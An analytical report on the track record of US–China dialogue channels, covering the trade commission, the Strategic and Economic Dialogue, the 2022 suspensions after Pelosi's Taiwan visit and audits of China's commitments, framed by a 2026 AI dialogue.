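# The track record of US–China dialogues, and what it suggests for a channel on AI risk

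## The dialogues and the ways to judge them

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a standing dialogue on advanced AI, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments have run channels on trade, economics, climate, cyber intrusion, narcotics, human rights and military safety since 1983, and the record of these channels is the closest evidence of what one on AI might deliver and how long it might last.

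A dialogue mechanism, or channel, is an arrangement between the two governments for their officials to meet or communicate repeatedly on a set subject. Each formal meeting is a round. A commitment is a statement in an agreed text that one or both governments will do something.

The oldest of these channels is the Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade, the trade commission for short. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige and China's trade minister, Chen Muhua, launched it in 1983, according to the Commerce Department's fact sheet *U.S.-China Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade* (2008). The two commerce ministries ran it for twenty years. After President George W. Bush met Premier Wen Jiabao in December 2003, the governments put a Chinese vice premier in charge to get higher-level attention for unsettled trade disputes, according to an American summary of results, *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004).

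The Bush administration added two more forums. According to a US official's account on the USC U.S.-China Institute's website, the Senior Dialogue grew out of a 2004 commitment by Bush and President Hu Jintao to discuss "big picture" strategic questions. The Treasury Department led the other forum, the Strategic Economic Dialogue, from 2006. In April 2009, Barack Obama and Hu announced a single successor to both, the Strategic and Economic Dialogue (Wilder, *The U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue*, 2009). By its last round, more than 90 smaller dialogues and consultations had grown out of it, according to Wu's *The S&ED* (2016).

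| Channel | Subject | Lead agencies (US / China) | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade | Trade disputes, market access | Commerce, later with the US Trade Representative / commerce ministry, later a vice premier | 1983 | 2016 |
| Human Rights Dialogue | Prisoners, law, religious freedom | State / foreign ministry | 1990 | 2015 |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | Safety of ships and aircraft | Defense / People's Liberation Army | 1998 | Still meeting in 2025 |
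| Senior Dialogue | Strategic questions | State / foreign ministry | 2005 | 2008 |
| Strategic Economic Dialogue | Long-term economic questions | Treasury / a vice premier | 2006 | 2008 |
| Strategic and Economic Dialogue | Economics, security, climate and much else | State and Treasury / a state councilor and a vice premier | 2009 | 2016 |
| Climate Change Working Group | Emissions, clean energy | State / National Development and Reform Commission | 2013 | 2016 (a later group met in 2024) |
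| High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime | Hacking, requests for evidence | Justice and Homeland Security / Ministry of Public Security | 2015 | 2016 |
| Comprehensive Dialogue, in four parts | Security, economics, law enforcement, society | State, Treasury, Justice and others / their counterparts | 2017 | 2018 |
| Economic and Financial Working Groups | Economic policy, financial stability | Treasury / finance ministry and central bank | 2023 | 2024 |
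| Counternarcotics Working Group | Fentanyl and its ingredients | White House / Ministry of Public Security | 2024 | Open at the end of 2024 |
| Economic and trade consultations | Tariffs, trade | Treasury and US Trade Representative / a vice premier | 2025 | Eighth round, 2026 |

China's commerce ministry said the eighth round of the economic and trade consultations included a first exchange on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

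### How a round works

The cabinet officers who lead the dialogues do little of the work. *U.S.-China Trade* (2014), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the preparation for the economic half of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue. The Treasury first asked other American agencies for their priorities and exchanged the resulting list with its Chinese counterparts. The two sides then negotiated the wording of a joint fact sheet. The trade commission prepared its rounds through 16 working groups of American and Chinese officials, on subjects from steel to intellectual property. From 2010 it also held a mid-year review, where officials checked selected promises from the previous round and proposed results for the next.

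The round itself then took place once a year, alternating between Washington and Beijing. Susan Thornton, a former acting assistant secretary of state, worked on the Strategic and Economic Dialogue. In *What the U.S. got out of China engagement through the S&ED*, a podcast published by The China Project, she recalled that more than a hundred Chinese officials, and probably a couple of hundred, would fly to Washington for the round. Daniel Jasper, who co-led an audit of the same forum, had heard cabinet-level participants complain that they had only a few minutes to speak. Negotiators were still arguing over the text during the round, so the meeting served as their deadline.

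Afterwards the governments published the fact sheet, which American officials treat as the official list of commitments. The Treasury issued one fact sheet with China for the economic half, and another on its own about the benefits for US workers and companies.

Follow-up was looser. Officials generally assumed that each side would carry out its promises by the next annual meeting, but fewer than one in five of the Chinese trade and investment commitments that GAO examined included a date. Companies, trade associations and embassy staff supplied much of the information about whether anything had changed. Some working groups met often, such as the one on intellectual property, which met twice a year, but the Steel Dialogue had met four times since 2005. Because one forum met in summer and the other in winter, officials got what Jasper called "two bites of the apple" each year, which helped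 a little.

The whole sequence could take years. In 2009, for example, the trade commission held a program for officials and businesses on who is liable when people infringe copyright online. China made commitments on the subject in 2010 and again in 2012. American officials credited those commitments with bringing about a ruling by China's Supreme People's Court that anyone who facilitates online infringement shares the liability.

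American negotiators usually wanted China to change a particular rule. Thornton traced this to the American legal system, in which anything not covered by a law is permitted. China had many areas without written rules and governed more by campaigns, so the Americans wanted written regulations so that companies and foreign governments would know what to expect. The Chinese side seldom asked for changes to American law. Thornton guessed that this was because Chinese officials had so often been told that the executive branch cannot make commitments about what Congress will legislate.

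A broad statement of principle also serves a purpose inside the Chinese system that it does not serve in Washington. Jasper explained that when working-level talks were stuck, the two sides would agree on a general sentence at the top. Senior Chinese officials could then pick out their own priorities within it and send instructions down to the ministries, and the next working-level meeting went further. Vague language in a fact sheet may therefore be an early step in a process, or it may mean nothing, and an American reader cannot tell which from the text alone.

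Wu, a Chinese researcher writing in 2016, valued the forum mainly for building trust, managing differences and sending proposals up to the two presidents. But the contrast is only a tendency, and Beijing also wanted specifics when it was waiting for the Americans to act. Vice Premier Wang Qishan pressed for a clear timetable of American actions when the Americans would not settle China's complaints about its market-economy status and US export controls, according to *U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue* (2017), a background brief in the National University of Singapore's research archive.

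### Output, outcome and additional effect

An output is something a dialogue itself produces, such as a joint statement, a list of commitments or a contact point. An outcome is a later change in the world, such as a law passed, goods bought or intrusions stopped. The additional effect is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the dialogue.

Suppose that at a round of talks in June, China promises to drop a fee on imported hearing aids, and on November 1 it does. The promise in the fact sheet is an output, and the removal of the fee is an outcome. If the health ministry in Beijing had already planned, before any American raised the matter, to drop the fee on the following March 1, the dialogue ended it four months early. If importers were paying $1 million a month, the dialogue's additional effect was to save them $4 million. If the ministry had planned on November 1 all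 along, the additional effect was zero, though an auditor would still mark the promise as kept. And if China had meant to keep the fee forever but halved it because of the dialogue, the promise was broken but the dialogue still did some good.

Critics of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue have long argued that China only promised what it was going to do anyway. Jasper accepted that his audit could not prove causation, but replied that even if the critics were right, the Americans helped to shape the changes, because the two sides shared draft laws and commented on them. This is reasonable, and it implies that the dialogue affected what a rule said even where China would have adopted the rule anyway. He also argued that China's course after the forum ended shows what happens without one. This argument is weak, because a tariff war and a pandemic followed within four years, and nobody can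 separate their effects from the effect of losing one annual meeting.

### How channels stop

A government suspends a channel when it announces a halt, usually in protest at something else. A channel lapses when the rounds stop without an announcement, as the trade commission's did after 2016.

Linkage means making cooperation on one subject depend on the other side's conduct on another. Both governments have practiced it. In June 1989, after Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, President George H. W. Bush suspended high-level official exchanges with Beijing. This linked the killings to trade promotion, an unrelated subject, and the trade commission did not hold its seventh session until 1992, after what the Commerce Department called a four-year hiatus.

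### The suspension package of August 2022

China was responsible for the largest single case. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, on August 2 and 3, 2022. China began military exercises around the island, with missile launches, and on August 5 announced eight measures against dialogue and cooperation with the United States. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the measures, using "canceling" for three and "suspending" for the other five.

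| Canceled | Suspended |
|---|---|
| Talks between theater commanders, the officers in charge of each side's forces in a region | Cooperation on returning illegal immigrants |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks, a working meeting of the two defense ministries | Legal assistance in criminal cases |
| Meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | Cooperation against transnational crime |
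| | Counternarcotics cooperation |
| | Climate talks |

The Chinese-language version suggests that the three cancellations were less final than the five suspensions, even though "canceling" sounds more final in English. *PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan* (2022), published by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research center, translates the three canceled items as a phone call, a working meeting and a meeting of the maritime mechanism. On that reading, China called off particular meetings and left the underlying arrangements in place, which fits the later resumption of the maritime talks. The five suspensions covered whole fields of cooperation. The ministry did not say when, or on what conditions, any of the eight would resume.

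It also left trade, finance and contacts between the presidents off the list. Three days later, a reporter asked which lines of communication remained open. The ministry's spokesperson, Wang Wenbin, named none and answered that dialogue requires sincerity in the first place (*Regular Press Conference on August 8, 2022*).

Beijing gave Pelosi's visit as its reason, and the announcement cited her disregard of China's "strong opposition and serious representations". At her *Regular Press Conference on August 5, 2022*, another spokesperson, Hua Chunying, called China's countermeasures "justified, necessary and proportionate" and said that Washington should have stopped the trip. Wang gave the fullest explanation at his *Regular Press Conference on August 10, 2022*. He said that the one-China principle is the political foundation of China's relations with other countries. He also said that Pelosi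 was the third-ranking figure in the US government, had flown in on a military aircraft and had described her trip as official, and that the administration had connived at it despite four months of Chinese warnings. He concluded that the United States would bear all the consequences.

The White House had summoned China's ambassador, Qin Gang, over the military exercises the evening before the announcement (PBS, *China cuts off vital US contacts over Pelosi Taiwan visit*). Its spokesman John Kirby then called the closing of the channels "fundamentally irresponsible" and said that it punished the whole world (Fox News, *Kirby reacts to China's live-fire drills near Taiwan*, 2022). Secretary of State Antony Blinken argued against linkage the next day in Manila, saying that the military channels were vital for avoiding miscommunication and that governments "should not hold hostage cooperation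 on matters of global concern" because of their differences (transcript, *Joint Press Conference with Foreign Secretary Enrique Manalo*, 2022).

In its announcement, the ministry did not accuse the Americans of any failure within the eight channels. Wang later added grievances related to a channel's subject, but only for climate. He cited a US Supreme Court ruling that limited federal power over emissions and American sanctions on Chinese solar companies. He also said that China would keep its own targets, with emissions peaking before 2030 and carbon neutrality before 2060, and would stay in the multilateral negotiations. How much the suspension harmed the climate therefore depends on how much the bilateral talks would have added to those efforts, and Blinken and Wang were in effect giving opposite estimates of that.

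For the military channels, the timing is more serious. China called off the meetings in the same week that it fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan, when a misunderstanding was more likely than usual. Counting rounds of talks considerably overstates the value of a safety channel that works in calm years but closes in a crisis.

### The kinds of evidence

Audits of promises compare published commitments with what each government later did. They cover many cases, but a government that kept a promise might have done the same thing without it. The auditors may also have a stake in the answer. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker peace organization, co-sponsored the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *Lessons Learned from the U.S.-China S&ED*, a 2021 audit of nearly 1,000 commitments. The Quaker group's announcement, *Researchers find engagement with China yielded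 significant benefits to the United States*, includes a call to revive "this successful tool of diplomacy". This bias may not have changed the scores, but it is a reason to check how the researchers assigned them.

Trade and health statistics measure outcomes directly, but many other things also affect them. In a 2008 fact sheet, the Commerce Department credits the trade commission with contributing to a rise in US–China trade from about $5 billion in 1983 to $387 billion. China's economy also grew enormously in those years and the country joined the World Trade Organization, so the commission's share of the rise could be anything from negligible to substantial.

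Technical monitoring, such as a security company's count of network intrusions, does not depend on what either government says. But it counts only the intrusions that are detected, so a fall in the count can mean fewer attacks or better-hidden ones. Military incident records are also incomplete because they contain only the encounters that someone chose to report.

Participants can describe things that no fact sheet records. Thornton recalled that Chinese officials stonewalled an American proposal for a conservation area in the Antarctic until her colleagues got a meeting, through the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, with the Chinese coast guard, which turned out to have authority over the decision. Her account is probably true, but people who spent years on a dialogue have reason to remember it as useful, and those who were shut out of it or gave up on it have reason to remember it as useless.

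The closest thing to a test of what a channel adds is to compare what happened when the governments rebuilt their channels, as they did in 2017 and 2023. There are very few such cases, and governments tend to restart channels when relations are already improving, so it is hard to separate the effect of the channel from the effect of better relations.

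## What official auditors found about the trade commission

The trade commission lasted longer than any other economic channel, from 1983 until its last plenary, the full annual meeting, in November 2016. After its promotion at the end of 2003, two cabinet members led the American side: the Secretary of Commerce and the US Trade Representative, whose office (USTR) negotiates trade agreements. The commission's 16 working groups changed as the trade did, and the governments added one on trade and investment, for example.

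By the early 2010s the US trade deficit with China exceeded $300 billion a year, and some members of Congress doubted that the talks were achieving much. Three House members asked GAO what China had promised in the trade commission and in the economic dialogues led by the Treasury, and how US agencies were following up on those promises. GAO began its review in May 2012 and published its findings in February 2014.

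### How GAO counted the promises

The auditors counted commitments from the fact sheets that the governments issued after each round. The trade commission's sheets were bulleted lists, and GAO generally counted each bullet as one commitment. The Strategic and Economic Dialogue's sheets from before 2013 were written in paragraphs that mixed several topics. GAO split a paragraph into separate commitments when, for example, it contained more than one intended action. GAO acknowledged that no single method is correct, and that someone else might have counted each paragraph as one commitment and reached a different total.

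GAO left out promises that only the United States had made, so the audit cannot show how well the United States kept its promises. The audit also covered only the trade and investment part of the economic dialogues. When China made the same promise in several years, GAO counted it each year.

The total came to 298 commitments. Two analysts sorted them into 11 subjects, assigning up to three to each commitment, and the whole team discussed every commitment before settling the categories.

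| | Trade commission, 2004–2012 | Economic dialogues, 2007–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments by China, alone or jointly | 184 | 114 |
| Most common subjects | Intellectual property (34%), technical and regulatory barriers (24%) | Investment (26%), multilateral issues (23%), transparency (21%) |
| Made by China alone | 76% | 25% |
| About a particular industry | 110 | 11 |
| With a timeframe | 17% | 18% |

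In the trade commission, Americans mostly complained about particular Chinese practices and China agreed to address them. Drugs and medical devices accounted for 28 of the commission's commitments, agriculture for 19 and software for 18. The Treasury's dialogues focused more on joint statements about how both economies should work.

The commitments varied widely in size. In 2008 China agreed to let seven American poultry plants resume exports immediately, while in 2012 it committed to treat foreign investors fairly. USTR complained to GAO that counting commitments can mislead readers about which subjects matter most. GAO agreed that the commitments were unequal but kept the count as a useful summary.

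Another reason for caution about the 184 Chinese commitments is that the American side itself wrote the trade commission fact sheets that record them. By contrast, the two governments negotiated every word of the Treasury dialogues' joint fact sheets. American officials also told GAO that the commitments in the trade commission's sheets are political and have no legal force.

Only about 50 of the 298 commitments came with a timeframe, including a 2011 promise to publish the procedures for licensing telecommunications equipment by the end of that year. Leaving out a date was sometimes reasonable, since a promise of fair treatment has no natural end point, and the next annual meeting served as an informal deadline for many other commitments. But without a set date, the Americans can never point to a day by which China had to keep its promise.

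### Why the auditors could not say how many promises China kept

GAO asked US officials where the government recorded whether China had kept its promises, but did not investigate China's conduct. The officials replied that no single document covered all the promises. One Commerce Department employee kept a spreadsheet on the trade commission's promises for personal use in briefing senior officials, and the department stressed that the spreadsheet did not represent anyone's official position. The State Department kept a single spreadsheet, but only for the strategic half of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue.

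For trade, officials referred the auditors to nine annual reports by USTR, on subjects from telecommunications to subsidies. Only one of the nine dealt with China alone, and it mainly covered China's obligations as a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO). No law required USTR to cover the dialogues' commitments in any of them. GAO searched all nine for the 2010 and 2011 commitments, using keywords and reading the relevant passages, and found that USTR had not reported whether some of them were kept. In 2010, for example, China promised that its state-owned enterprises would buy and sell on purely commercial grounds, but USTR did not report in any of the nine whether this had happened.

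USTR defended its reports as already comprehensive and said that some commitments did not deserve a mention. Commerce pointed to the cost of more reporting. Officials also said that they briefed Congress in person, and that publishing too much would weaken the American position in ongoing talks. This last argument is somewhat persuasive, but it does not explain why the agencies lacked a shared internal record.

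Some promises were also inherently hard to check. Officials told GAO that they could easily see whether China had passed a law, but not whether it had followed a "general policy direction". Some legislators and companies wanted the agencies to measure exports or sales instead, and a senior official saw the appeal, because a government can remove one trade barrier and put up another. The agencies could name only one such commitment. In 2012 both countries promised conditions in which sales of legitimate products that depend on intellectual property would rise in line with the two countries' standing as major producers and consumers, but set no numerical target. Purchase targets in dollars came only with the Phase One agreement of 2020.

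American agencies checked on China's promises through the working groups, the mid-year reviews and contacts with companies. But after ten years of negotiating these promises, they had no single record of which ones China had kept. This was an American failure, and it would have taken little effort to fix.

### Twenty-two promises about software

Software companies lose sales when government offices run unlicensed copies of their products. China already banned pirated software in central and provincial agencies, and in 2004 it promised to extend the ban to local governments. It added state-owned enterprises in 2006. In 2010 it promised to set up systems for managing software in government agencies and to budget for buying and replacing it, and in 2011 it promised more resources for inspections. GAO counted 22 software commitments made by 2013, 18 of them from the trade commission.

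This could be slow progress. A ban has little effect in an office that has no money for licenses, and the promise of a budget came six years after the promise of a wider ban. But the Americans may also have kept asking for the same thing because they were not getting it.

GAO tried to trace ten of these commitments, nine made in the trade commission from 2008 to 2011 and one in the Strategic and Economic Dialogue in 2011. It searched USTR's nine reports for each one but could not determine what had happened to most of them.

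In 2011 China promised that its provincial governments would finish switching to legal software by mid-2012, and that it would publish the results of its software audits. In its 2013 survey of foreign trade barriers, USTR wrote that it could not verify that the provinces had finished, because China had published too little. A month later, in its annual report on intellectual property, USTR wrote that they had finished. GAO could not tell whether China had failed to finish the switch or had only failed to report on it.

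This promise was much better drafted than most, with a date, a defined set of offices and a duty to publish, yet the US government still gave two different answers on whether it was kept. Even confirmation that it was kept would not have shown whether the offices later went back to pirated copies.

### Three offers and no agreement

The WTO's Government Procurement Agreement opens government purchasing to foreign bidders. In early 2014 it covered the United States and 41 other WTO members. Each member lists the agencies and state enterprises whose purchases it will open. A country that wants to join offers its own list, which the existing members can reject as too narrow. The Americans repeatedly used the trade commission and the Treasury's dialogue to get better offers from China.

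| Promise | Content | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic and Economic Dialogue, May 2010 | A revised offer by July 2010 | China submitted it. USTR wanted it to cover governments below the central level and some state-owned enterprises |
| Trade commission, December 2010 | A second revised offer before the WTO committee's last meeting of 2011 | China submitted it. USTR said that it excluded too many state-owned enterprises |
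| Strategic and Economic Dialogue, May 2012 | A comprehensive offer that responded to the members' requests, before the committee's last meeting of 2012 | China submitted it in November 2012. USTR again reported concerns |
| Strategic and Economic Dialogue, July 2013 | Another revised offer by the end of 2013 | China told the WTO committee that it expected to submit one |

China kept the first three of these promises by submitting the offers it had said it would. But it still had not joined the agreement when GAO published its audit, so American companies had gained no right under it to bid for Chinese government contracts.

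The promises may still have sped up the negotiations. The United States also made more specific requests over time, first demanding any revised offer and later specifying what it should contain. But even if every round had sped up the negotiations, three years of kept promises had not opened the market.

### A recall rule that China dropped

At the trade commission in 2009, China promised to eliminate redundant regulations on medical device recalls. Industry representatives in China later told the American embassy that China had effectively done so.

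This evidence is thin because it reached GAO at third hand, but it is fairly believable. Companies that sell medical devices know which recall rules they have to follow, and they had no obvious reason to tell the embassy that a problem was solved if it was still costing them money. The promise was also easy to keep, since it concerned one set of rules that China could drop without giving up any larger policy.

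Promises could easily drop out of the public record. In 2011, for example, China also agreed to exchange information with the United States on medical device safety standards during 2012. USTR did not say in its reports for 2012 or 2013 whether the exchange took place, although American officials were supposed to take part in it.

### What a count of promises can show

GAO's count is a good guide to what the Americans wanted. It shows that they raised intellectual property every year from 2004 but seldom obtained dates, and it shows how the two forums divided the work. The count does not measure success, and failure can even increase it.

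Suppose that in 2006 China promises to abolish two rules. It abolishes the first within months, and the promise never comes up again. It leaves the second in place and repeats that promise to the Americans every year through 2010. GAO's method would count one commitment for the first rule and five for the second. An auditor who checked all six would find that China had kept one of them, even though it had abolished one of the two rules.

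The procurement offers distort the score in the opposite direction, because China received new credit for each step of a process it had not finished. Any percentage of promises kept therefore depends heavily on how the auditor counts repeated promises and promises to take only procedural steps. The same is true of the later audit of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, which did score outcomes.

### The Trade Representative's verdict

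GAO recommended clearer reporting and later closed the recommendation as implemented. USTR made modest changes. It rearranged part of its survey of trade barriers, added an update on a commitment it had previously left out, and named its annual report on China's WTO compliance as the one place to look for the status of promises made in the dialogues.

USTR declared the dialogues a failure in one of these annual reports, the *2017 Report to Congress On China's WTO Compliance*, published in January 2018. It concluded that years of high-level talks had produced only "incremental market access improvements" and the repeal or modification of measures that China should never have issued. USTR wrote that China took modest steps on isolated problems and sometimes made broad commitments under pressure from the top, but did not keep them.

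Unlike GAO, USTR gave a list of promises that it considered broken:

- China promised four times between 2010 and 2014 that foreign companies could decide freely whether to transfer technology. According to USTR, Chinese regulators continued to require or pressure them to do so.
- China promised three times in 2010 and 2011 not to favor domestically owned or developed intellectual property in government purchasing. At the commission's last meeting in 2016, the Americans presented more than 30 provincial and local measures that still did.
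- China promised in 2015 and 2016 to speed up its reviews of genetically engineered crops and to make specific changes to the process. After the 2016 Strategic and Economic Dialogue it issued a new measure that added delay and left out the promised changes.

The crop case is the most damaging because China issued a new rule that went against its promise. The 30 purchasing measures are also solid evidence that China had not fully kept its promise, because they are published and anyone can look them up. But USTR did not say how many such measures had existed in 2010, so readers can't tell whether Beijing had done most of what it promised or very little. The claim about technology transfer is harder to check because USTR relied partly on confidential accounts from companies.

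USTR also pointed to the trade deficit in goods, which grew from $124 billion in 2003 to $350 billion in 2016. That growth adds little to the evidence about the commission, because various factors affect a trade imbalance, as USTR conceded, and a promise about recall rules or software licenses could have changed it only slightly.

USTR had reasons to be harsh. It was then investigating China's technology practices under Section 301, a US law that allows tariffs without the WTO's approval, and a history of fruitless talks strengthened the case for using that law. It had also lost its formal role in the talks. In April 2017 Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping replaced both older forums with the Comprehensive Economic Dialogue, and GAO noted that USTR had no defined role in it.

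USTR blamed the failure entirely on Chinese policymakers. GAO's audit casts some doubt on this. US officials had mostly accepted promises without dates, and they tracked the results without keeping a consolidated record or reporting clearly to the public. Better records would probably not have persuaded China's leaders to give up state control of the economy, but they might have exposed the broken promises years earlier.

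### The reply, and the argument in 2026

Former officials and researchers who defend the dialogues have mostly defended the Strategic and Economic Dialogue. On The China Project's podcast, Rorry Daniels, who worked on the later audit, responded to the complaint that China does not follow through on its commitments by saying that the audit's data do not show such a pattern across the dialogue as a whole. Jasper added that this larger dialogue had put "a lot of wind" in the trade commission's sails by giving momentum to work already under way.

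Thornton's recollections support both the critics and the defenders. She said that in the economic talks, unlike in the security talks, officials could set up their subjects in advance to demonstrate progress. That is a sensible way to negotiate, but it also means that a good rate of delivery may partly reflect the choice of easy subjects, which is close to what USTR alleged.

Businesses had mixed experiences. They confirmed that China had dropped the recall rules, but some also wanted to judge the dialogues by sales, which suggests that a list of removed barriers did not satisfy them.

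China rejects USTR's premise. When a later edition of the compliance report appeared in 2024, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of misrepresenting lawful trade and denounced US "unilateralism and bullying", according to Asia News Network's *US report ignores China’s role in global trade* (2024).

Much of the disagreement is about the purpose of the talks. In a later report, summarized by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, USTR attributed the "vast majority of the harm" from China's trade practices to its state-led economy, and only a small part to violations of WTO rules. By that standard, the dialogues would have failed even if China had kept all 298 promises. A company that wanted one recall rule removed would judge them differently, and both judgments are consistent with the evidence. The commission could at least sometimes remove particular obstacles, but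 there is no good evidence that it changed the system that produced them.

The argument revived in 2026, when the two governments planned a Board of Trade. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), called it "a fancy word for a committee or a dialogue group" and compared it to the two old forums, in a discussion published by CSIS (2026). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, urged the US government to drop the idea. Its *Comments to USTR Regarding the Scope and Operation of a Mechanism* (2026) listed the trade commission among similar efforts that had failed, and cited GAO's 17 percent as evidence that most of the commission's promises were vague. This goes further than the audit, which found that most promises had no timeframe. That is a weakness, but GAO did not find that China had broken them.

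The current Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, seems to expect less from China than his predecessors did. According to California Insider, he recalled that during Trump's first term Beijing crossed out so much of a broad draft deal that it was clearly not going to change some of its practices. Kennedy says Greer wants the board to begin by finding about $30 billion in products for tariff cuts. Tariff rates are public and importers pay them, so it will be much easier to check whether either government has lowered them than it was to count the licensed software in China's provincial offices.

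## What an audit of outcomes found about the Strategic and Economic Dialogue

When Henry Paulson became Treasury Secretary in 2006, the trade commission was still the highest-level economic forum between the two governments. He later wrote that American dealings with China had become "mired in perhaps a hundred diffuse low-level exchanges", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED)* (2015), a briefing for members of Congress. Each American department lobbied its counterpart ministry in Beijing, which often had no authority to change anything. Paulson wanted to bring the departments together and deal with officials senior enough to act.

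The Strategic Economic Dialogue, which Henry Paulson led for the United States, held five rounds between December 2006 and December 2008. The Americans used them to press China for faster currency reform, more access for foreign service companies and a social safety net that would let Chinese households spend more.

The two governments discussed security separately and at a lower level, usually between deputy or under secretaries. Thornton recalled on The China Project's podcast that many people in Washington thought economics had too much weight in the relationship, and that Chinese officials were not taking the security talks seriously. The Obama administration therefore merged the security and economic talks in 2009. Some Treasury officials thought the State Department was trying to take over some of their responsibilities. With the financial crisis at its worst, American officials were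 coordinating with Beijing almost daily, so nobody doubted that the economic talks would continue in some form.

The new Strategic and Economic Dialogue had two tracks. The Secretary of State led the strategic track with a Chinese state councilor, who ranks just below a vice premier. Hillary Clinton and Dai Bingguo chaired that track in 2012, according to the U.S. State Department's *Joint Statement on the U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue* (2012), and John Kerry and Yang Jiechi succeeded them. The Treasury Secretary led the economic track with a vice premier, first Timothy Geithner with Wang Qishan and, by 2015, Jacob Lew with Wang Yang.

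The forum grew quickly. Twelve American cabinet officials and agency heads attended the first round, along with 15 Chinese ministers, vice ministers and agency heads. About 400 Chinese officials, including 13 ministers and 40 vice ministers, came to Washington for the seventh round in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue 2010 Outcomes of the Strategic Track* (2010) lists 26 results. By 2015 the number for that track was 127, more than a third of them on climate, energy and the environment, according to The Diplomat (2015). Wang Yang counted over 70 more on the economic track that year, according to the space journalist Leonard David, and over 60 in 2016.

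Thornton said that cabinet secretaries kept joining because each had a cross-border problem and wanted to meet the Chinese official responsible for it. One dialogue even covered how to set up national parks. For one round in Washington, the organizers took over the atrium of the Reagan Building and curtained off parts of it as meeting rooms.

### How the auditors checked the promises

The governments called every item on these lists an "outcome", but most were outputs. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy and the American Friends Service Committee collected over 900 items from the 2010 to 2016 rounds, and six researchers took about 150 each.

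Daniels said on the podcast that the researchers first looked for commitments in each item and asked whether they could measure them. Many were too vague, she said, such as a promise to strengthen cooperation in Africa's Great Lakes region, where any test of success is partly subjective. The researchers then searched public sources for evidence that the governments had kept each promise, such as a new regulation, a signed agreement or data on emissions. Where they found nothing, they interviewed officials, mostly below the top level, who had worked on the forum at the departments of State, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security and at other agencies.

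They put the results online in two spreadsheets, one for the State Department's lists and one for the Treasury's. According to the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *Strategic & Economic Dialogue Databases* page, the researchers recorded the commitments in each item, whether each could be measured, whether it could be verified, and how much progress they found, with sources. The committee invites corrections from anyone with credible evidence.

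Jasper claimed in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *Engagement Revisited* (2021), the announcement of the audit, that China kept "the vast majority" of its commitments. The announcement gives no percentages for promises kept, partly kept or impossible to verify. Those percentages matter because Daniels said the researchers could find no data on many items. If auditors examined 900 promises, found evidence on 500 of them and concluded that China kept 450, "the vast majority" would fairly describe the 90 percent kept among the promises they could check. It would be misleading as a description of all 900, because they would have confirmed only half.

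The auditors were not neutral about the forum. Thornton, who directed the project, had worked on the forum as a diplomat, and the officials her team interviewed had also spent years on it. Still, in almost every interview, someone said that parts of the forum had outlived their usefulness. The item-by-item spreadsheets are also a safeguard, because skeptics can look up a score that seems generous and check its source. The two governments had given readers much less to check. In 2014 they simply declared that they had reviewed the "successful implementation" of the previous year's results, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue Outcomes of the Strategic Track* (2014).

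### From a fax number to an email link

One of the results that surprised Daniels most was about satellite collisions. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in a weapons test and left more than 3,000 large pieces of debris in orbit, according to *Managing China's Rise in Outer Space* (Rose, 2020). Objects in orbit travel at about 17,500 miles per hour, so even a tiny fragment can damage a spacecraft. The US military tracks the larger objects and warns satellite operators around the world when two are likely to pass too close to each other.

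When the forum began, however, the Americans had only a fax number to warn China of a possible collision, and Daniels suggested that faxes to such numbers often went unanswered. Frank Rose, who worked on the problem as an assistant secretary of state, described an equally slow route through diplomats. The Christian Science Monitor's *Conflict resolution in space* reported that a warning went from the military's space operations center to the Pentagon, then to the State Department, the embassy in Beijing and a contact in the Chinese foreign ministry, and then had to pass through the Chinese bureaucracy.

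At the June 2015 round, the two governments agreed that they needed further talks on how to resolve close approaches in orbit safely. Officials discussed this again at the first meeting of a new Civil Space Dialogue, which SpaceNews described as advancing the strategic track's results on space. By November they had a direct link between the American operations center and the Beijing Institute for Telecommunications and Tracking. Daniels called it a real-time email link and credited the relationships officials had built through the forum.

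The link was a clear improvement on the old route, but later events cast doubt on how well the two countries used it. In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that satellites owned by the American company SpaceX had twice passed dangerously close to its space station. China said it had emailed American officials several times and received no reply. The United States answered that it was "unaware of any contact or attempted contact", SpaceNews reported. American officials complained in turn that China rarely acknowledged their warnings about its crewed spacecraft.

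Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, still described communication with China's space agency as "extremely crude" in October 2025, according to The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety*. He said that NASA would warn the Chinese of a close approach, ask them to hold still while it moved its own satellite, and often get no answer. Once, the Chinese moved anyway. But he added that the day before he spoke, the Chinese agency had for the first time contacted NASA about a possible collision and offered to move its own satellite.

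Drew was talking about the two civilian agencies, but the 2015 link connected a military center with a Chinese tracking institute, so his complaint does not prove that the link failed. Some of the difficulty also came from US law, because Congress had barred NASA since 2011 from most bilateral cooperation with China. Still, the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang called for "a more timely" channel, such as a hotline, according to the South China Morning Post, and the Council on Foreign Relations later recommended a hotline too, as reported in Payload's *US Should Create Space 'Hotline' With China, CFR says*.

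The talks around the link did not last either. The two governments held their first Space Security Talks in May 2016 and a second meeting that December. As of 2020, Rose had found no public sign that they had continued, and he wrote that the Trump administration had largely neglected the subject. An auditor could reasonably count the 2015 link as a success, but it is useful for warnings only if people on both ends keep answering.

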